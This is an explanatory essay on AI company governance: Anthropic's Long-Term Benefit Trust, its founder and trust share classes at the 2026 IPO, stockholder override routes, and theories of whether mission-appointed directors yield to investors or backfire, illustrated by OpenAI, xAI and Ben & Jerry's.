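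Trustees cannot order Anthropic to cancel a release. The prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who thought a model too dangerous would first have to advise executives not to release it. If that failed, the trustees could press the directors they had elected to overrule management, and replace any who refused. Four directors who agreed could then outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. Each step takes time, and dismissing the chief executive went badly for OpenAI's board.

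Some press accounts credit the Trust with more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important company decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the lawyers' article mention only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter in force that October: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The pseudonymous author supposes the notice gives trustees time to act through their directors. That reading fits the company's own descriptions better than a formal veto does.

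### The founders' stock and the employees' stock

The Trust shares control with Anthropic's seven co-founders. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two directors, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The offering replaced these separate elections with a single general vote for all three seats, and the founders dominate that vote through Class F stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the classes differ, and the other details below come from Anthropic's filings.

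| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote a share, with 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
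| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells or how many of their own shares the founders give away. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Founder control of this sort is common, but the Trust is unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

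The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which would leave the decision to the other investors. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

After that, the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, and investors could no longer replace all of their directors in one year. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for the foreseeable future and the Trust to run it once enough founders leave. If someone with no duty to the mission came to hold the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

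Anthropic justifies the founders' vote by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but they also have a large financial stake in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this wealth, which would still leave about $4 billion. Anthropic's 2023 argument about investors applies to anyone with that much stock, whatever their intentions.

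### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's lawyers built in ways to change the Trust because nobody had tried one like it, and their article describes three. Trustees and stockholders can agree on an amendment. Trustees and directors could also agree on one until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this last route a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter, the Harvard researchers, call it a kill switch.

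The required majority was supposed to rise as the Trust grew more powerful and the technology more dangerous. According to the aggregator site Longterm Wiki, before November 2025 one route required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and some non-voting stock, and another required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The reported threshold from then until the offering is 85%. This means holders of slightly more than 15% of the eligible votes could protect the Trust by withholding their support, compared with slightly more than 25% under the 75% threshold.

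Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. In a post, loops read the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026 and found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trustees. The only clause for converting Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, so loops concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The Trust also seems to be a party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might limit whom it can choose as directors.

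The 85% figure applies to the private company, and there is no good reason to apply it to the public one, which has different classes of stock. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the founders presumably cannot do it alone. Employees probably take part through Class E stock, since it carries no economic rights and gives its holders votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections".

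If Mowshowitz is right, the offering changed who poses the greatest threat to the Trust. The 2023 failsafe was meant to protect stockholders in general. Now Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, have no vote on general matters, and everyone who bought shares in November belongs to the side with 49.9% of the vote, against 50.1%. Outside investors who disliked the trustees would first have to win over the founders, while the founders and employees already work together every day.

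Critics were suspicious of the override long before the offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from 2024, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. It objected that the company had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It added that such a body is useful only if it can defy people with enormous incentives to get their way. This is hard to achieve even when the drafters are sincere, and the events at OpenAI had shown that formal power may differ from actual power.

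The designers reply that an unbreakable Trust would be reckless. Anthropic has said that new institutions are rarely right at the first attempt, and five people who choose their own successors could go badly wrong with nobody able to correct them. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because the kill switch gives investors a way out if a mission-driven body starts to destroy the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the two do not think Anthropic has solved the underlying tension.

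Both sides can be right, because an override that takes a broad coalition limits the trustees seriously in some disputes and only slightly in others. If investors want a quick release but the trustees and founders object, the investors cannot do much about it. But if the chief executive wants the release and the staff agree, the founders and employees may be able to override the trustees legally. The same kind of coalition brought Altman back to OpenAI, though staff there had to threaten to resign, and Anthropic's may only have to vote. The trustees would be best protected in such a dispute if employees agreed with them or the founders disagreed with one another.

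The reply also depends on when stockholders would use the override. Keeping it for a Trust that is acting irrationally does little harm to the Trust's purpose. But if stockholders would use it over a single expensive delay, trustees will know that and may never ask for one. The charter and prospectus can't settle which is true of Anthropic, because that depends on what the founders and employees would tolerate.

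### What the Trust has done

The Trust has put at least four people on Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data-software company Confluent, served for about two years. The others are Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. No other seat was available for Liddell, according to loops, who inferred from this that the Trust had appointed him. Hastings is now the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

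Anthropic had promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by September 2027. On April 14, 2026, it announced that Narasimhan's appointment had achieved this. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust, gave a qualified yes to the question of whether it really elects a majority.

That majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, the board had three directors the Trust had elected and three it had not. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So Dario Amodei would normally have decided if the board had split evenly over a dangerous model.

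The trustees were partly responsible for this, since they had the right to fill the seat. They may have been searching carefully, and perhaps they could have appointed someone quickly in an emergency. But a dispute over a release may not leave time for a search, and new directors need time to learn the business before they can cast well-informed votes.

Only one of the Trust's first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. He chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other four were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington; Ben Bernanke, a former chair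 of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October.

The fifth place has been vacant since August, and it was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Its last occupant was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21. Kahn reports that Cuéllar left after about seven months to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But a rule against holding stock does not stop a trustee from becoming an executive, and a trustee who hopes to become one has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

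None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise the Trust is meant to have. This supports Mowshowitz's doubts about the Trust as a safety body, though its members do have relevant experience. Fontaine works on national security, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to act on incomplete information about a possible disaster. But if two AI researchers disagreed about whether a model could escape human control, all four trustees would be judging a question outside their fields.

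Apart from appointing directors, trustees mostly advise. According to press reports, they encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, which the company gave only to selected organizations in April 2026. If the reports are accurate, this is the best available evidence that the Trust affects decisions about dangerous models. It is weak evidence of the Trust's power, though, because management also chose the limited release, so the case does not show what would happen if executives rejected the trustees' advice.

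The trustees have also commented in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company's progress toward five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. It ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. A public statement could be useful in a dispute, since OpenAI's old board lost support partly because it explained so little. But an annual commentary in a company report is a poor place to start a dispute, and it comes too late to affect a release that is days away.

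No public conflict has tested the Trust. As far as outsiders know, its trustees have never removed a director or forced management to delay a model, and stockholders have never tried the override. Executives may be avoiding proposals that the trustees would oppose, which would mean the Trust is working unnoticed. But outsiders can't distinguish this from the trustees agreeing with management on everything important, or disagreeing and letting the matter drop.

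## The case that investors and staff prevail over safety-minded boards

Many legal scholars expect bodies like Anthropic's Trust to give way when safety and profit conflict. Fried and Reiter describe the standard critique of mission-appointed directors as the worry that they will do too little. Even sincere directors with full legal control of a company need investors, computing suppliers, founders and researchers, any of whom can do the company great damage by leaving.

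### Amoral drift

The fullest statement of this view is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time.

Hart and Zingales's argument is about takeovers. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers a high price for its shares. A stockholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because one small holding won't decide the outcome. If enough stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting first, which leaves the bidder no extra profit with which to fund a higher price. Hart and Zingales suggest remedies that take power away from ordinary stockholders,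 such as shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted remedies of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these remedies guard against the wrong people, because the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", the indispensable employees and suppliers who hold a stake in the company's profits. A research team that walks out or a cloud provider that cuts off its servers can do more damage than an unhappy investor who sells. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

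Startups give investors and staff shares because they have little else to offer. Good researchers are scarce and expensive, young companies are short of cash, and banks seldom lend to them. But shares change what employees want. If a product launch has a 60% chance of doubling a company's value and a 40% chance of bankrupting it, an employee paid only a salary gains nothing if it succeeds and loses a job if it fails. An employee with $5 million in shares has a 60% chance of ending up with $10 million, or $6 million on average, and so has a reason to favor the launch. Fear of unemployment might normally restrain that employee, but AI researchers can find new jobs quickly.

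OpenAI's employees had large sums at stake. In February 2024 employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The historian O'Mara (2023) argues in *Can Firms Act Morally?* that stock awards discourage employees across the technology industry from campaigning against their employers.

The chapter uses this mechanism to explain Altman's return in 2023, with the caveat that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. The mechanism pulls a company toward profit only if investors and staff have both the power to hurt the company and a financial reason to use that power. The events of 2023 are much better evidence of the power than of the financial reason.

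### Who can afford to walk away

Within weeks of Altman's return, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. In a 2024 review for Jotwell, Matteo Gatti draws two arguments from the article. The first is that a company's charter binds the company but not its staff, so Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its owners by hiring Altman and his colleagues. The second is that a charter strict enough to rule out profit-seeking would drive investors to rivals with vaguer promises.

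Tallarita's first argument generalizes from a single case, and his second is economic reasoning about how investors behave. He still does not give up on boards altogether, and recommends directors with more varied viewpoints and boardroom habits that reward preparation and real debate.

OpenAI's former profit cap shows that a creative rule may do little to restrain investors. It limited some investors' returns to 100 times their investment. A cap at that level would have allowed Microsoft $1.3 trillion in profit on its $13 billion. A tighter cap might not have helped much either. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that large technology companies often invest in a startup to get early access to its products or to sell it cloud computing, and a cap on investment returns does not limit those benefits.

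Weiss also explains how investors without a board majority can still influence a company. Venture capital firms invest in rounds, so their leverage grows as the startup spends what it has. If they refuse to fund the next round, other investors may take that as a sign of trouble. An investor can therefore demand an early launch as a condition of further funding. Founders have similar leverage, because investors may regard a startup that has lost its founder as "an empty shell".

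Weiss uses a small model to show why even directors who care only about society might give in. In the model, a startup is about to run out of money. Adding a safety feature would raise its product's value to society by 10 units but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. The directors assign a value of zero to closing the company.

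| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What directors do without pressure | What they do under pressure | Cost of the pressure to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the directors give in because a less safe product, worth 5, is still better for society than no product. In the top row, they let the company close. So the model predicts that investors will get these directors to reduce testing, delays and safeguards on products the directors consider useful, but it does not predict that the directors will release something they expect to do more harm than good.

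That distinction is less reassuring when the risk is disputed, because directors don't know which row applies. If some directors think the product is worth 5 and others think it is worth −15, an investor only has to persuade the optimists.

The model also assumes that the investor will carry out the threat. An investor who lets a company fail loses its own stake, so the directors might do better to call the bluff. Tallarita's argument about hiring helps explain why Microsoft's threat was believable in 2023, since Microsoft could have continued the work with OpenAI's staff. Weiss bases the conclusions on the model and on research into startup finance, and declines to generalize from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few.

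Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, reach a similar conclusion through legal and institutional analysis. They compare ordinary companies, nonprofits and hybrids such as OpenAI, and argue that hybrids lack enforceable accountability. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they add that public-interest directors usually have neither stockholders behind them nor money to bargain with, "rendering their influence largely symbolic". They are mainly concerned with the reliability of the knowledge that AI models produce, but their point about bargaining also applies to catastrophic risk. A director from a venture firm can offer the next round of funding in return for a delay, while a mission-appointed director can offer only arguments or threats. However, "largely symbolic" understates the influence of directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

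### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI adopted a legal form meant to protect a public purpose, the benefit corporation, and then abandoned it. SilverFlume (2023), Nevada's online business registry, dates the articles of incorporation of X.AI Corp. to March 9, 2023. The registry labels them "for-profit", but benefit corporations also make profits, so the label doesn't show whether xAI was one from the start. The Information found the benefit corporation status in a filing from late November of that year. The stated aim was a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

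On paper, xAI took on stricter reporting duties than its rivals. Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. Fan and Nguyen explain that Delaware law requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

By about May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation and become an ordinary one. It had held that status for a little over a year if the status dated from the company's founding, or about six months if it began with the November 2023 filing. On May 26, 2024, xAI announced it had raised $6 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Musk had first sued OpenAI that February, accusing it of abandoning its public mission.

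The timing is consistent with investors having demanded the change, but it does not show that they did. xAI also had no independent board for them to defeat. Fan and Nguyen describe Musk as its only director, so the person who adopted the benefit status could also drop it. The case therefore does little to show that investors overpower safety-minded directors, though it is good evidence that benefit status protects little when nobody independent of the founder can defend it. The change attracted so little notice that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the benefit corporations a year later.

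OpenAI had a harder time loosening its structure. Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its restructuring plan, and in May 2025 the company said its nonprofit would keep control. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company".

### How a board might hold out

The drift toward investors and staff may not be inevitable, because the directors who lost in 2023 had prepared badly. They could have recruited a successor whom staff respected, warned major partners and published specific reasons. A board can do much of its preparation before any dispute, for example by announcing which test results would lead it to stop a release. Employees would then know the rule when they joined, and the chief executive would find it harder to call its use a coup. The need for secrecy still limits preparation, because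 directors who want to dismiss an executive have to decide whom they can trust with the plan.

Another reply is that researchers' power to leave can help a board. Some people join AI companies because they care about the mission, and they could threaten to resign if management overruled the directors on safety. This is plausible at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. But people who lose such arguments often leave, and the remaining staff are then less likely to support the board. Fried and Reiter note that the OpenAI researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left after Altman's return.

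A company could also tie pay to safety, giving employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds two difficulties with this. Whoever measures safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while the harm from today's research might appear much later. The chapter also discusses bonds that a company would not have to repay if it kept to its mission. The money raised could replace shares in employees' pay, but few investors would want to buy the bonds.

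Investors' leverage also depends on how badly a company needs them. The law firm Goodwin's memo *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that sought-after AI founders can limit investors' vetoes, for instance to sales of the company that return less than an agreed multiple of the investment. Mira Murati negotiated terms at her new company that prevent investors from taking over the board as they put in more money, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025). These deals weaken the claim that whoever supplies the money is in charge. But they do little for safety-minded directors, because the power goes to founders with large stakes of their own.

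Foundations have long controlled some for-profit companies, mostly in Europe. Research cited in the Harvard chapter finds these companies fairly profitable and suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners. According to the chapter, trustees with one-year terms, like Anthropic's, are unlikely to come to feel that way. Fried and Reiter observe that the mission of the foundation controlling the drug company Novo Nordisk fits well with investors' interests, so its directors have not had to choose between the two, whereas an AI company's directors might have to.

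### What Anthropic's share offering changes

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 weakened some of these pressures and probably strengthened others. As a private company, Anthropic had to persuade a fairly small group of large investors in each funding round. It can now sell shares to the public, so one investor's refusal matters less. The hostile bidder that Hart and Zingales describe also could not take control, because even a bidder who bought every share on the market could not outvote the founders or gain the Trust's seats.

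The relief will last only until the money runs out. If Anthropic spends faster than it earns, it will have to raise more, and a low share price would make that expensive. Even after the offering, Amazon and Google have leverage because they supply Anthropic with computing power as well as capital.

Before the offering, employees could sell shares only occasionally and learned what they were worth from funding rounds. Now the market sets a price every trading day, so if the board delays a model, directors and employees may see the share price fall within minutes. A $10 fall would cost each founder about $2.4 billion on paper, including about $480 million on the fifth of their shares they have not pledged to give away.

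A public market also lets employees sell their shares, and those who have sold enough can afford to support a costly delay or resign over a dangerous release. This could eventually make staff more independent, but new stock grants would renew their interest in the share price. For the next few years, the offering seems more likely to increase pressure from employees than to reduce it. That pressure matters more at Anthropic than elsewhere if founders and employees can together override the Trust.

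### What would count against the view

The view that investors and staff prevail over safety-minded boards can become impossible to refute if its supporters explain every safety measure as good for business and every year without board intervention as surrender. But imagine the directors appointed to protect a company's mission withdrew a highly profitable model for six months, against the wishes of the chief executive and the largest investors. The view would be hard to defend if, a year later, those directors were still in office and the company had kept most of its researchers and funding without reversing the decision.

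A counterexample would have to involve a large cost to investors, since even the critics expect them to tolerate small sacrifices. A delay that the chief executive wanted anyway would not count, because the directors would not have overruled anyone. A board that survived only because a state attorney general intervened would be a weaker counterexample, since its own authority would not have been enough.

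## The case that mission-appointed directors can backfire

Fried and Reiter write that mission-appointed directors "can be worse than useless". They accept that such directors may give in to investors and staff, but they also worry that the directors may instead do too much and damage their own cause.

### Directors who answer to nobody

The argument concerns what Fried and Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried and Reiter describe them as "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as directors ordinarily do for stockholders. Principals can control agents by threatening to dismiss them or by tying their pay to results. But investors usually can't dismiss guardians, and nobody can tie guardians' pay to how much they benefit humanity, because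 there is no agreed way to measure that.

Guardians are supposed to give up profit for the mission, so costing investors money is not in itself a failure. Fried and Reiter consider the arrangement a clear failure when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They call this "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker where they think it first happened.

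They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with the investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission bodies also control Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, but those companies have no outside investors to override.

Fried discloses past work as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper discusses, but does not identify the dispute or the hiring side. Readers therefore have some reason to compare the paper's judgments with other accounts.

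### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes and make money. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever, the British consumer-goods company, bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Israel Hayom's *Ben & Jerry's clash with Unilever makes Israel a test case* (2022). To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an eleven-member board with nine independent directors. Those nine elected their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of them could remove a fellow independent director.

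The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all employees reported. The independent directors could therefore object to what the company did, but they had no staff to carry out a different policy.

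The disputes stayed private for two decades. Salon (2025) reports that Unilever backed out of creating a $5 million fund, which upset Cohen. The directors opposed the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008 and say Unilever gave way. They sometimes considered suing. The business still grew, and the columnist Beth Kowitt calls those years "a happy union" that produced a €1 billion brand.

The open break came over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. Zinger also sold it in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. A license amendment that October limited Zinger to "the State of Israel", but the sales continued. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their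 location, so Zinger apparently could not stop selling in the settlements without also stopping sales in Israel.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the directors told NBC that this was not their position. Unilever said it was fully committed to Israel. It also said it had always recognized the independent board's right to handle the social mission, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Ben & Jerry's nixed West Bank sales*.

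Unilever reversed the decision in June 2022 by giving Zinger permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territories, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. Zinger had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew the license, but no longer needed anyone's consent. The directors sued, but in August a federal judge refused to block the plan. The judge said Ben & Jerry's had not shown that the plan would hurt the social mission or confuse customers, Fortune (2022) reported. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose in consultation with Unilever, and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective.

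The directors sued again less than two years later, in November 2024, accusing Unilever of withholding the payments and censoring statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. It had already announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and in December 2025 they became a separate company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this at least partly to escape the directors, and write that the spin-off shields Unilever's investors from any further harm. That slightly overstates the protection, because Unilever kept just under 20% of Magnum (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

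Magnum soon removed Mittal and two other directors by introducing a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, and the two who remained had ties to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

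### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period around the announcement. The company was worth about $150 billion beforehand, and its shares fell as much as 6% that July. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

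The directors probably caused only part of this fall. Unilever also published disappointing results that month, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. The article they cite for the 6% fall appeared three days after the announcement, under a headline that blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino's larger figure covers a longer period, so other causes had more time to contribute, including Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, which became public in January 2022. Comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies just after the announcement would give a fairer estimate, but neither Gioino nor Fried and Reiter do this.

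The political reaction is easier to trace to the directors. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, which was under 1% of Unilever's value at the time. When a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so the company loses little unless the sale lowers the share price.

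Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged Jope to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. But Peltz's fund specialized in underperforming companies, and the failed GSK bid had also hurt Jope's standing. The dispute clearly led to lawsuits and bad publicity and took up management time, but nobody has shown that it cost Unilever $10 billion.

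### The same pattern at OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see double trouble again in OpenAI's removal of Altman in November 2023. The directors risked wiping out the investors, and most of the directors lost their seats when Altman returned. Sutskever and Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later left and founded competitors. OpenAI, they write, "may well have been rendered less safe as a result". They concede that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, but argue that the outcome was the same whatever the motive. They doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis.

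Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring left the danger in place, because the OpenAI Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. They don't expect another crisis soon, since whoever chose the current directors presumably wanted people who would behave differently from the old ones. Slowing OpenAI down would also do the public less good now that rivals have caught up, and its engineers could take a canceled project elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over decades, as people and politics change. In 2000, for example, it would have been hard to predict that the quiet directors of Ben & Jerry's would have successors who fought Unilever over sales in the West Bank.

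### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Some well-known companies have had mission bodies for a long time, which might reassure investors. Fried and Reiter reply that these bodies mostly want the same thing as investors, a profitable company. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and its trustees choose their own successors. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation appoints a majority of the stockholder-elected directors.

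| Company | Who guards the mission | What the guardians are supposed to pursue | Conflict with investors, according to Fried and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Trustees of a charitable trust | Income for a school and its students | Minor |
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation | A stable company, medical research, diabetes care and humanitarian causes | Minor |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | The social mission and the brand's integrity | Severe |
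| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's directors | AI that benefits all of humanity | Potentially severe |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The public benefit, balanced with profit and the interests of people affected | Less than at OpenAI |

The Hershey trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other goals ahead of profit, because the school depends on the company's dividends. Most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's aims also need steady income.

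The distinction between these two companies and the other three is sound, but OpenAI falls between the two groups. Its Foundation owns a large stake in the for-profit company and can spend its share of the gains on causes its directors favor. Fried and Reiter accept that this gives the directors some reason to protect profits. That incentive might make another crisis less likely, but it would do so by making the directors more reluctant to stop a lucrative model.

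### Whether Ben & Jerry's supports the theory

The theory depends on only three companies. Investors could not remove the guardians at two of them, and Anthropic has had no public crisis. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its breakdown and OpenAI's for-profit arm about four, so there have been two crises in about 25 combined years. Ordinary boards also make ruinous decisions, and Fried and Reiter do not estimate how often. Their cases show that guardians can backfire, but not that they do so more often than other directors.

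It is also unclear how far the Ben & Jerry's directors set back their own cause. Zinger was already selling the ice cream in the places they objected to, and would probably have continued if they had stayed silent. Their decision led Unilever to make Zinger's rights permanent, which was a defeat, but it also separated the Israeli business from Ben & Jerry's, and the settlement brought promises of money for causes the directors supported. They failed to end the sales, but they partly succeeded if they mainly wanted the company to take no part in them. Fried and Reiter suggest that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

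The owners won most of the important fights, a result that fits Fried and Reiter's theory no better than it fits the theory that investors prevail. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) found the independent board "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, and more effective than contractual promises. Later events have weakened that judgment. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf, though they could challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

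Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly to weaken the social mission, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which lost its funding from the company, plans to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). Greenfield resigned in September 2025, blaming Unilever for the company's loss of independence (Fortune, 2025). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December 2026 (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

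Fried and Reiter answer that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as impossible to remove, and that the directors did considerable damage in that time. This is a fair reply, though the case may also show a problem with directors who can make announcements but lack the power to carry them out. OpenAI's former directors had full legal control of their company, so their failure needs a different explanation.

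Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on an international conflict, and much of the damage came from politicians and investors who objected to it. A board that held back a dangerous AI model would lose sales, but it might gain public support, particularly if later tests confirmed the danger. The two cases are more alike in how vague the companies' missions are. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had little to do with Ben & Jerry's historical causes, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan". A mission that "benefits all of humanity" is even vaguer, so future guardians of an AI company could use their safety powers for causes its founders never considered.

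### Structure or execution at OpenAI

OpenAI's investors were badly frightened in 2023 but suffered no lasting loss, as the price of employees' shares in February 2024 showed. Fried and Reiter's case about OpenAI therefore depends mainly on the claim that the company became less safe. Nobody knows how safe it would have been if the directors had not removed Altman. Sutskever and Murati already distrusted him, so they might have left anyway. They also took their expertise to new companies, so it was not lost.

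Much of what went wrong, including the unchecked evidence and the lack of allies, looks like poor execution. Directors elected by investors could have made the same mistakes, and better-prepared mission-appointed directors might have succeeded in removing Altman.

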